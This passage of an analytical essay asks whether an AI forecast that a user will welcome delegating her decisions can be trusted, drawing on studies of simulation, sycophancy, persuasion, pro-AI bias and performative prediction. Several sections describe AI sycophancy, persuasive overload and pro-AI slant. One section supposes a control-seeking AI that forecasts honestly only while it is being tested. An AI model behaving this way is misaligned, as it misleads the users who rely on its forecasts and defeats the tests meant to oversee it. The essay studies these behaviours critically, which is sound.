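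The largest tests of whether language models can predict what a particular person will say come from survey research. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with their life stories. The participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and filled in the General Social Survey, which covers topics such as politics, religion and family. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads what a participant has said about herself and tries to answer as she would. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict and removed survey questions that overlapped substantively with the interview.

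When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers 79.5 per cent of the time, which is a reasonable guide to how predictable they were.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
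| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, race and politics barely improved on giving everyone the same answer, but what they had said about their life helped a good deal. The best simulation in the table closed about two-thirds of the gap between giving everyone the most common answer and the participants' own consistency ((72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67). This is evidence that a language model can learn something about an individual.

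Earp and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study as showing a higher accuracy of about 85 per cent, which they say approaches people's own consistency over two weeks. But *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85 per cent was already measured relative to that consistency, so the simulations matched fewer than 85 per cent of the answers. Using the table's figures on the same scale, giving everyone the most common answer scores 59.3/79.5, or about 75 per cent, so a company could quote a number like that without having learned anything about its customers.

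The simulations did worse at predicting what people would do with money. In the economic games, where every choice lay on a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the most information was off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when something is at stake. Similarly, Mara may praise independence in her diary without showing what she would give up for it.

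Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, obtained much weaker results. They built a digital twin of each person from that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on topics including privacy, luxury goods and the job market, and compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes. To score accuracy, they divided the size of each error by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833.

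The twins averaged 0.748. Models given only demographic facts averaged 0.746, models given no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629. Most of the apparent success came from general patterns in how people answer such questions, and the personal details together added 0.014 to the score.

Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. This was higher than the 0.145 achieved with demographic facts, but it accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. That variation matters to Mara because she wants to know whether she is one of the customers who will be glad. An earlier version of Park's study compared the different answers of a single person. This can give a much higher correlation,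 because a model can do well by knowing that nearly everyone prefers holidays to dental work.

Park and colleagues confirm that simulations from demographic facts resemble a generic person more than the individual, but their best prompted simulation agrees with the individual 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time. They used a newer model than Peng, but their questions were also closer to the interviews the model was given, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between the two studies is due to better models. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. Peng's twins faced unfamiliar situations, and Park's simulations did no better than the average at predicting choices in games. The weaker results are probably the better guide for somebody who has never delegated her decisions,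 because doing so would be unfamiliar too.

### Keeping up with preferences that change

These studies compared predictions with what people wanted at around the time they supplied their data. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can detect that someone's preferences have changed. Real conversations don't record when or why this happens, so the researchers created 360 simulated users and gave each of them six months of conversations with an assistant. In one example, a user enjoys Socratic discussion but comes to prefer direct advice when she becomes a chief executive. She mentions the new job but never says that she wants a different style of answer. The model has to choose the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which matches her old preference.

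The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly on 52.8 per cent of 4,245 questions. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, which is possible because the test included only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations. All 25 were less accurate when a preference had changed, though by only 2.7 percentage points on average. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies.

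Those differences are small, and the models also did badly on unchanged preferences. A test on 200 changed preferences gives stronger evidence that models fail to work out what an event implies. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra was right in 28.5 per cent of cases and Gemini 4 Argon in 63.5 per cent. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help either model, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Argon's by 11. Without that sentence, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases after reading what the user had said about the event.

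The service would have an even harder job with Mara. The models in HorizonBench could read about an event that had already happened, but to forecast that she will be glad, the service would have to predict how she will change because of something she has not yet done.

Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, the participants described a new experience they were planning and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again at the next survey. After 17.5 per cent of the experiences that went ahead, between two and five of those ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Because of the base-rate trap, a system that always predicted no such shift would be right more than 82 per cent of the time and still miss every shift, and these are the changes Mara is worried about.

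The participants also forecast their own ratings, so researchers can use the data to check for projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. However, the sample is unusual because nearly all the participants were under 40 and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training.

### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

A system can also predict your behavior accurately but get your preferences wrong. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that is meant to learn your preferences by tracking what you eat, and that orders more of it. This works well for milk. But you can't resist Doritos when they are in front of you, so you used to buy only a few small bags. When the pantry detects that you have finished them, it orders bigger bags, and soon you are eating far more Doritos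 than you want to.

They call this an inversion problem because you have to work backwards from what people do to what they think or want. They compare it with sonar. A submarine commander needs physics to convert the time a sound takes to return into a distance. Similarly, you can infer little about what someone values from a click without some psychology, because people click when they are tired, tempted or not paying attention.

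Kleinberg et al. describe an audit of Facebook that found this problem. Facebook's Feed ranks posts by how likely you are to engage with them. In the United States, it ranked posts from friends of another race lower, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. Yet when asked, users seemed to value posts from both groups equally. The researchers found no such pattern in the tool that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure appeared to make the bias worse.

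For the company that wants Mara's custom, the equivalent of a click is leaving the service on. Suppose that 60 of 100 customers are glad they delegated and 40 are not. Of the glad ones, 50 keep the service on and 10 leave because of the cost. Of the others, 30 keep it on because leaving is a nuisance and 10 leave. A system that predicted perfectly who would stay would have a likelihood ratio for gladness of only

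(50/60) / (30/40) ≈ 1.11.

If Mara learned from this system that she was certain to keep the service on, her probability of being glad would rise from 60 to 62.5 per cent. Collecting more data about who stays could not raise it further, because the system already predicts that perfectly. The company would need to learn why people stay, perhaps by asking them at a quiet moment or by making it very easy to leave and seeing who does. Even then it would be measuring gladness, which a system can make easier to predict by changing the person.

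### From the existing record to five years of delegation

The company might instead cite its model's success at forecasting elections or interest rates, which would usefully show that the model can weigh evidence and state sensible probabilities. An election has one result that everybody can look up, and forecasters who disagree about it can combine what they know. They also make many forecasts and soon find out which were wrong, so they can correct their overconfidence. But no record will contain Mara's unshaped judgement or show how she would have felt if she had declined, and nobody can find out for five years whether she approves.

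The tests on individuals are more relevant, but they mostly concern one answer or choice at a time. Suppose a system correctly predicted which option Mara would prefer in each of 100 decisions about money, work and health. She might still hate a life in which AI made those decisions, because she minds not making them herself. She might also tolerate any single month of it but find five years stifling. Accurate predictions of individual choices give some evidence about whether she would like delegating them all, but nobody has shown how much.

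The tests also cover much shorter periods than Mara's five-year forecast. Park's participants repeated their answers after two weeks, and Li's study lasted 13 weeks. Suppose that over the five years Mara has 12 experiences like the ones Li's participants planned, each with an independent 17.5 per cent chance of causing a large shift in some of her preferences. The probability that none of them does so is 0.825¹², or about 10 per cent. This is only a rough illustration, because some of the shifts might be temporary and some of the movement in the ratings may have been ordinary inconsistency. But it suggests that a system could predict Mara's preferences quite well over two weeks and still predict poorly what she will want in five years.

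Success at predicting stable preferences also doesn't show that a system can predict changed ones. If an interview showed that somebody valued independence, Park's simulations could use this to predict her answers to a survey soon afterwards. But delegation might change how much Mara values independence. Two customers could have written almost identical diaries before they joined, and one might come to love having less on her mind while the other misses handling disputes with her bank. To predict which of them Mara will resemble, a system would need to learn from people whose values changed under delegation, and Villiger doubts that suitable records exist.

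The most relevant record would pair forecasts made before people joined with what those same people said after five years, including those who had left. Mara could then check whether the system predicted better than a single forecast applied to everyone. A company that has offered the service for only three years cannot have such a record.

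## Checking who gains from a favourable forecast

Without a record of that kind, Mara has to judge the forecast partly by who produced it. The company earns a fee if she signs up, and probably earns more if she hands over more decisions. The language model that writes the forecast may have picked up unintended habits in training, such as agreeing with the person who asks or speaking too well of AI. An AI system might also have an interest of its own in running more of her life. Any of these could slant the forecast, but Mara would have to correct for each differently.

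### What slant does to good news

Suppose Mara starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that she would be glad. One forecaster tells "you will be glad" to 95 per cent of the people who would be glad and 75 per cent of those who would not. The likelihood ratio is 95/75, or about 1.27, so hearing this forecast raises her estimate only to 56 per cent. Another forecaster tells the same thing to 80 per cent of the people who would be glad and 20 per cent of those who would not. That likelihood ratio is 4, which would raise her estimate from 50 to 80 per cent.

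By contrast, an unfavourable forecast from the slanted forecaster would lower Mara's estimate to about 17 per cent, because it goes to 5 per cent of the people who would be glad and 25 per cent of the others, a ratio of 0.2. If a company tells her not to buy its own product, she should probably listen. But she is unlikely to get such a forecast, since at even odds only 15 people in every 100 do.

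Mara also may not know which forecaster she is dealing with. If she thinks the two are equally likely, 87.5 per cent of the people who would be glad get a favourable forecast, as do 47.5 per cent of those who would not. A favourable forecast then brings her estimate of the chance that she would be glad to about 65 per cent.

### What an interested company can still tell her

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser can communicate when his interests differ from the listener's. In their model, the adviser knows something the listener doesn't, nobody can check what he says, and his words affect the two of them only by changing what the listener does. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

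Their simplest example fits Mara quite well. Let *t* be the share of her decisions that she would do best to delegate, from 0 to 1, and suppose she thinks every value equally likely. The company knows *t* but would like her to delegate *t* + *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share she delegates and the share that would be best for that side.

If *b* = 0.1 and Mara believed exact figures, the company would say 0.4 when the truth was 0.3. She could expect this and subtract 0.1, but then the company would do better by saying 0.5, so no exact figure stays believable.

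A vague message can be credible. Suppose the company says "a little" when *t* is below 0.3 and "a lot" when it is above. Mara responds with the midpoint of each range, so she delegates 0.15 of her decisions if she hears "a little" and 0.65 if she hears "a lot". If *t* is exactly 0.3, the company wants her to delegate 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers her to hear "a little" if *t* is lower and "a lot" if *t* is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

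In general, the company can use *N* different believable messages only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

| How much more the company wants her to delegate (*b*) | Most messages she can believe |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells her nothing |

Mara shouldn't treat "92 per cent" as more precise than "probably" just because it has two digits. If the company makes the same profit from every new customer and loses nothing when one regrets signing up, it wants her to sign up whether or not she will regret it. In that case, she should give no weight to claims it loses nothing by making.

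In the model, Mara knows how far the company's interests differ from hers and discounts its messages accordingly. Someone talking with a persuasive AI may find that hard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade others. On British policy questions, the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters who had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In the last experiment, an AI system and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, compared with an unrelated chat.

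Much of the AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. How strongly listeners felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

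The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the researchers detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This is somewhat reassuring, but Mara could sign up on the day of the conversation, before the effect had faded. She might do better to ask for the figure and its evidence on a single page, and to decide some days later.

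### Agreement that comes from training

A language model can slant a forecast through sycophancy, a tendency to flatter its user or agree with them too much, even if nobody at the company wants it to. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) credits early measurements of sycophancy to Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that asking "are you sure?" reversed models' answers on 46 per cent of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It cites Sharma and colleagues, who blame training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones.

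Some reversals are improvements. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from wrong to right progressive and a change from right to wrong regressive. If Mara objects to the 92 per cent and the model lowers it to 70, she can't tell from the drop alone which kind of change she has caused.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines personal advice, which is closer to Mara's situation. Across 11 models, AI affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

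Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. Compared with those who got a non-sycophantic chatbot, those who got a sycophantic one rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. In another experiment, the effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. This should worry Mara, because a forecast given as a percentage looks very objective.

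In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants also rated the sycophantic model's answers 9 per cent higher, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its model on customers' ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic by accident, and would lose money by correcting the problem.

Not every study finds that people want agreement. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered 121 people three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The most popular, with 40 per cent of choices, argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. Participants were also warier of giving the AI more control, turning down all three advisers 38 per cent of the time when one would act on their behalf, compared with 12 per cent when they would only consult it. So there may be customers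 for an adviser that disagrees with them, though the choices about new tasks were hypothetical.

These measurements need some care. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found agreement and flattery on average across 30 tasks in conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but another language model did the rating. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* warns that researchers often use automated judges without checking them against human judgements, and that scores change substantially when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion. Cheng and colleagues checked their automated judge against human ratings, which is one reason to give their figures more weight.

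Sycophancy doesn't always favour delegation. If Mara writes that she is worn out by decisions, a sycophantic model will tend to predict that she will be glad she delegated. If she writes that she gave up a hospital job for her independence, it may well predict regret. Either way, the percentage she gets reflects her own mood, and she may mistake it for independent support. She could test for this by giving the same facts about her life in two separate conversations, writing as an enthusiast in one and as a sceptic in the other.

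### A good word for AI

A tendency to speak well of AI would push every customer's forecast in the same direction. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) looked for this tendency in 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model 100 questions about investments, studies, careers and start-ups, requesting five ranked recommendations each time. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, with an average rank of 1.23 when it did. AI may deserve those places, and nobody knows how often it should come first, so these results are not yet evidence of bias. The questions also asked for the best or most promising options "right now", wording that makes models recommend AI more often.

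The researchers' other two experiments compared the models' estimates with real figures. In the first, the models estimated salaries for 2,004 American jobs, half in AI and half outside it, matched by occupation, state, industry and pay level. They overestimated AI salaries by 11.0 per cent and the others by 3.5 per cent. The researchers then swapped the job titles in 495 matched pairs and changed nothing else. An AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10 per cent, although the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7 per cent more. In the second experiment, the models overestimated how many qualifications AI courses had awarded, by 28 per cent relative to neighbouring computing courses, so a general enthusiasm for technology can't easily explain the pattern. All 11 models' estimates were skewed towards AI in both experiments.

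This is good evidence that models overrate AI as a field, but weaker evidence about Mara's question. A model could exaggerate a machine-learning engineer's salary and still be realistic about what it is like to live with an AI system's decisions.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, studied something closer to delegation. In mid-2024 they asked eight models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms with 27 tasks, and every model rated the humans higher on average. They then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90 per cent of the time and the other half the time. The models tended to bet on the algorithm, often even when the human was the better predictor. When the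 task was predicting students' performance, for example, they bet on the algorithm in 70 per cent of trials, whereas an unbiased bettor would have chosen it in half.

When Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5, the models were much better at backing the stronger predictor. Their remaining preference for the algorithm was small and statistically borderline. But they put the algorithm ahead in the trust ratings more often than the older models had. Because the bias can shrink in one test and grow in another within 18 months, Mara would have to check for it in the particular model the company uses.

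Bias from training is at least easier to correct than bias from a commercial interest. If a model gives 92 per cent to people whose real chance is 80, and 72 to people whose real chance is 60, anyone with enough records can subtract 12 points to recover the real chances. If Mara starts subtracting 12 points, the model won't add another 12 in response. A company that wants her signature might, which is why the figures in Crawford and Sobel's model become vague.

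### Whether the system wants more control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that AI systems with very different final goals would have reason to acquire resources, because resources help with almost any goal. On this argument, a system with any goal that Mara's bank account could serve would have reason to prefer that she hand it over, even if the system didn't care about power for its own sake. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that systems with misaligned objectives could use persuasion to influence important decisions, including their auditors' decisions.

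Neither of these, nor the experiments on bias, shows that the company's present model slants forecasts to gain control. The models that bet on an algorithm gained nothing if it won. Trabelsi and colleagues cite findings that language models favour text written by language models, but familiarity could explain that as well as self-interest could. When Bo and colleagues described the algorithm as an "LLM agent" in one check, the 2024 models stated less trust in it than in a plain algorithm, whereas a system that favoured its own kind for work should have stated more.

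For now, a wish for control explains little that training and sales don't already explain. Mara still has a reason not to dismiss it, because tests might miss it. Slant from training should appear in test forecasts much as it does in real ones, so the company can measure it. But a system that was pursuing control and could recognise a test might forecast honestly until someone offered to let it make their decisions.

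### Who picks the futures

The company could also let Mara talk to a simulated version of herself at forty-six. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of something similar, led from the MIT Media Lab, with 192 participants aged 18 to 28 living in the United States. Each named a decision they were unsure about, such as choosing between law school and medical school, and said which option they were leaning towards. They also answered questions about their lives and hopes, and supplied a photograph and a voice recording.

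From these, the system built an avatar of the participant, thirty years older, that spoke in a clone of their voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote memories of the life that followed from one of the options and answered the participant's questions in character. The researchers designed the memories to show how each choice could turn out well. An avatar who had gone to law school would therefore sound pleased whether or not law suited the participant, so its pleasure has a likelihood ratio of 1.

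A control group of 37 people thought the decision over as they normally would. Another 38 talked to the self who had chosen option A, 39 to the self who had chosen option B, and 38 to both. The last 40 talked to both and to a third self, who had chosen an option C that the system devised from the participant's goals. For example, someone deciding between medicine and engineering might talk to herself as a professor of bioengineering. Most conversations lasted seven to ten minutes, and afterwards the participants said again which option they preferred.

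| Avatars | Change in preference | With avatars | Control | Reported *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and C | Chose C | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the avatars had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. A single avatar roughly doubled or tripled the shift towards its option, but neither result meets that threshold, although the abstract calls the increase significant. The result for A looks even weaker when recalculated. Its percentages correspond to 7 of 38 people against 3 of 37, and Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used, gives a *p*-value of about 0.17 for those counts even in its more lenient one-sided form. For B, the paper gives the control figure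 as 5.3 per cent in one place and 2.7 per cent in another.

The other two results are stronger. Their reported *p*-values match one-sided tests, and the stricter two-sided tests give about 0.03 for both. Meeting both selves changed more minds than thinking alone, and people moved in both directions. The result for option C is less surprising than it looks, because nobody had suggested it to the control group. Some of the people who chose it might have done so if a friend had mentioned it.

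The trial measured what people intended to do straight after the conversation, not whether they did it or were later glad. The results do suggest that whoever selects the simulated futures influences the choice, even when the simulation contains no evidence about which future is better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a careers service that has deals with certain employers and shows its users especially vivid futures in those jobs, so that each user would hear the sales pitch in her own voice. They recommend showing several futures by default and telling users that these are simulations, not predictions.

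If the company shows Mara only a contented older self who delegated, she should ask to meet one who declined to delegate. She should also ask to meet one who delegated and regretted it, because two contented older selves would still leave out the outcome she is worried about.

### Disclosure and second opinions

Making the company disclose its interest could backfire. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, and they exaggerated more when the estimators knew this. The estimators discounted the advice, but by too little, so their estimates were further from the truth than when they didn't know. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate to somebody who has been warned, and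 may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

The same could happen to Mara. Suppose her real chance of being glad is 60 per cent. Without disclosure, the company says 75 per cent, and she subtracts 5 points and ends up at 70. With disclosure, the company says 90 per cent, and she subtracts 15 points and ends up at 75, which is further from the truth even though she was more sceptical.

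Telling her that the adviser is an AI may not help much either. Cheng and colleagues gave participants identical replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. The label made no significant difference to how much the sycophantic replies affected participants.

A more specific disclosure would be more useful. Mara could work out the likelihood ratio if the company told her what share of the customers who were glad they subscribed had received a favourable forecast, and what share of those who regretted it had. She would learn nothing new from a statement that "we may benefit if you subscribe", because she had already guessed as much. A company also can't disclose a slant in its model that it has never measured.

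Mara could instead ask another company's model. Suppose each model gives a favourable forecast to 95 per cent of people who would be glad and 75 per cent of those who would not. If their errors are independent, two favourable forecasts have a ratio of (95/75)², or about 1.6, and raise her probability of being glad to 62 per cent. But models that learned from similar text and similar ratings will often be wrong about the same people. If 93 per cent of people who would be glad and 70 per cent of those who would not get favourable forecasts from both models, the ratio is 93/70, or about 1.33. Her probability is then 57 per cent, one percentage point higher than after the first forecast alone.

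All 11 of Trabelsi and colleagues' models overestimated AI, so this seems the more realistic case. The second opinion becomes useful when it differs from the first. On the same figures, the models' forecasts differ for 4 of every 100 people who would be glad and 10 of every 100 who would not, so a difference lowers her estimate to 29 per cent. A second opinion could help more if it came from somebody who doesn't share the slant, such as a former customer with nothing to sell, or from a forecaster separate from the company running the service.

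### A reputation to protect

The company could fairly reply that Crawford and Sobel's adviser speaks only once, whereas a business's forecasts affect its later sales, because customers who regret signing up will leave, complain and warn their friends. Suppose the company makes £300 from a customer who later regrets signing up, and loses £2,000 in future sales if she publicly blames the forecast. Misleading her then loses money on average if the chance of being blamed is above 15 per cent. A company that also loses money on customers who leave early has interests closer to Mara's, which means a smaller *b* and more messages she can believe.

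This is a good reason not to assume that every commercial forecast is worthless. But a wrong forecast hurts the company's reputation only if customers can tell it was wrong. Mara won't know for five years, and if she is unhappy then, she may blame her job or her age. The company's reputation will also depend on its customers' later approval, which steering can inflate. If people trust a sycophantic adviser more, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery may improve its reputation too.

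A company's concern for its reputation protects Mara least when one forecast matters much more than the others. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel describes an adviser who might be a friend or an enemy. The enemy can gain by giving accurate advice for a while, because the listener will then trust him when the stakes are high enough to make lying worthwhile. A company could forecast Mara's taste in films and restaurants honestly for years and still have a reason to exaggerate the one forecast that would bring in five years of fees.

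## Checking whether telling the forecast makes it true

Even a company with nothing to gain and an unbiased model could change Mara's future by telling her what it predicts. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and it fills up. If a bank predicts that a customer will default, it charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the bank example in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

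The bank's prediction harms its customer through the interest rate, even if the customer never hears the prediction. Mara does hear her forecast, and living with the service may also change her, but it could do that even if nobody had given her a figure. This section is about any effect of the figure itself.

### What Mara might do with the figure

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a figure one has just seen. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, describe two explanations for it. People may start from the figure and adjust too little, or they may treat it as plausible and then mostly remember things that fit it. Suppose that in five years the company reminds Mara of the 92 per cent and asks how glad she is. She might start from "very" and come down only slightly. She might also remember the phone bill that the service got refunded and forget the job it turned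 down. Her answer would then be more favourable even though her five years had been no better.

Her expectations could also affect the experience itself. If she expects delegation to be a relief, she may enjoy an evening with nothing to decide, but she might have found the same evening empty if she had expected to feel trapped. Her enjoyment would be real, even though the forecast helped cause it.

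Some feelings are hard to identify. After a month, Mara might feel rather flat and not know whether she is calm or bored. If she has heard the 92 per cent forecast, she may decide she is calm. That could affect whether she later keeps the service, because people are more likely to keep a service that calms them than one that bores them.

Mara may also act as she thinks others expect her to. Bauer and Gill point out that people often feel guilty about disappointing others. If the company has told her she will almost certainly be glad, she may be more patient with the service's early mistakes, or say she is glad because complaining would feel ungrateful.

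Or she may do the opposite. She gave up a hospital job for her independence and might resent a company telling her how she will feel. She could then look for faults in the service to prove the company wrong. Voters, similarly, may join the side that is ahead or rally to the side that is behind. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* notes that it is still disputed which is the norm, and that this may depend on the country and the kind of vote.

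Both reactions could occur among the same company's customers. Suppose that each customer has a 70 per cent chance of being glad without a forecast, and that hearing a forecast of 92 per cent raises this to 85 per cent for half of them and lowers it to 55 per cent for the other half. The average is still 70 per cent, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that its forecasts had no effect, although they had changed each customer's chance by 15 percentage points.

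### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and so change the economy it was about. The first formal replies came in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction would still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts that year.

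Let *R*(*p*) be the chance that Mara will be glad if the company tells her that the chance is *p*. A forecast is self-consistent if

*R*(*p*) = *p*.

Suppose *R*(*p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*. If the company tells her 92 per cent, her real chance is 86 per cent, so the forecast is wrong. If it tells her 80 per cent, her real chance is also 80 per cent, so the forecast is right.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a self-consistent forecast always exists if *R* is continuous, meaning that it never jumps. When there is only one number to predict, *R*(*p*) is a chance between 0 and 1, so *R*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 1. If *R* is continuous, the difference must be zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and there *R*(*p*) = *p*.

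This works for people who defy forecasts too. If *R*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, telling Mara 92 per cent gives her a 44 per cent chance of being glad, and telling her 20 per cent gives her an 80 per cent chance. But if the company tells her 60 per cent, her chance is 60 per cent, so the forecast is correct.

Without continuity, such a forecast may not exist. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome always happens if the forecast is below one half and never happens otherwise, so any single number the company announces is off by at least one half. A company that kept correcting its last mistake would alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

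One person might have a sharp threshold like this, but a large group probably wouldn't all share it. Even if they did, the company could look well calibrated. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may randomise can find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however abruptly people respond. In the example, the company could tell half of its customers 49 per cent and the other half 50. All of the first half and none of the second would be glad, making 50 per cent overall. Anyone who grouped forecasts of about 50 per cent together would find them accurate, even though a customer couldn't learn from such a forecast whether she would be glad.

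Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. His model is about markets, not one person's satisfaction, but it is a reason not to assume that the company can always find a self-consistent figure by adding information.

### Two forecasts that are both accurate

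Finding a self-consistent forecast doesn't settle much if there are several. Suppose that Mara's chance of being glad is 0.9 if she hears 50 per cent or more, and 0.2 if she hears less. If the company gives 1,000 people like her a forecast of 90 per cent, about 900 will be glad. If it gives them a forecast of 20 per cent, about 200 will be. Either way, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. (Continuity guarantees a self-consistent forecast, but as this case shows, there can be one without it.)

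*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* observes that a history of accuracy seems to be a reason to trust a predictor, even when nobody knows why it has been right. In this case, that history shouldn't reassure Mara much. If she saw only the records of people who had been told 90 per cent, she might think, in Perdomo's words, that the system is "just a great predictor". She wouldn't see that most of them would have been sorry if the company had told them 20 per cent instead.

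The figure could also affect whether she delegates. If regret would be twice as bad for her as gladness would be good, she should delegate only if her chance of being glad is above two-thirds. So she should delegate if she hears 90 per cent and decline if she hears 20 per cent, and neither figure would be a lie. If she declines, the company never finds out how she would have felt, so its records can't show that a low forecast deterred her from a life she could have enjoyed.

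The two forecasts have different expected Brier scores, but the difference doesn't help her. A self-consistent forecast of *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better.

| Forecast | Chance of being glad after hearing it | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |

A forecaster who wants the best score would choose 90 per cent here. But suppose Mara's chance is 80 per cent if she hears a forecast of 50 per cent or more, and 5 per cent if she hears a lower one.

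| Forecast | Chance of being glad after hearing it | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |

Now the forecaster would choose 5 per cent, because her feelings are easier to predict if she is almost certain to be sorry. Rewarding accuracy favours whichever future is more predictable, whether or not it is good for her. A company that wanted her fees would choose 80 per cent, so in this case its interest would be closer to hers than the forecaster's would.

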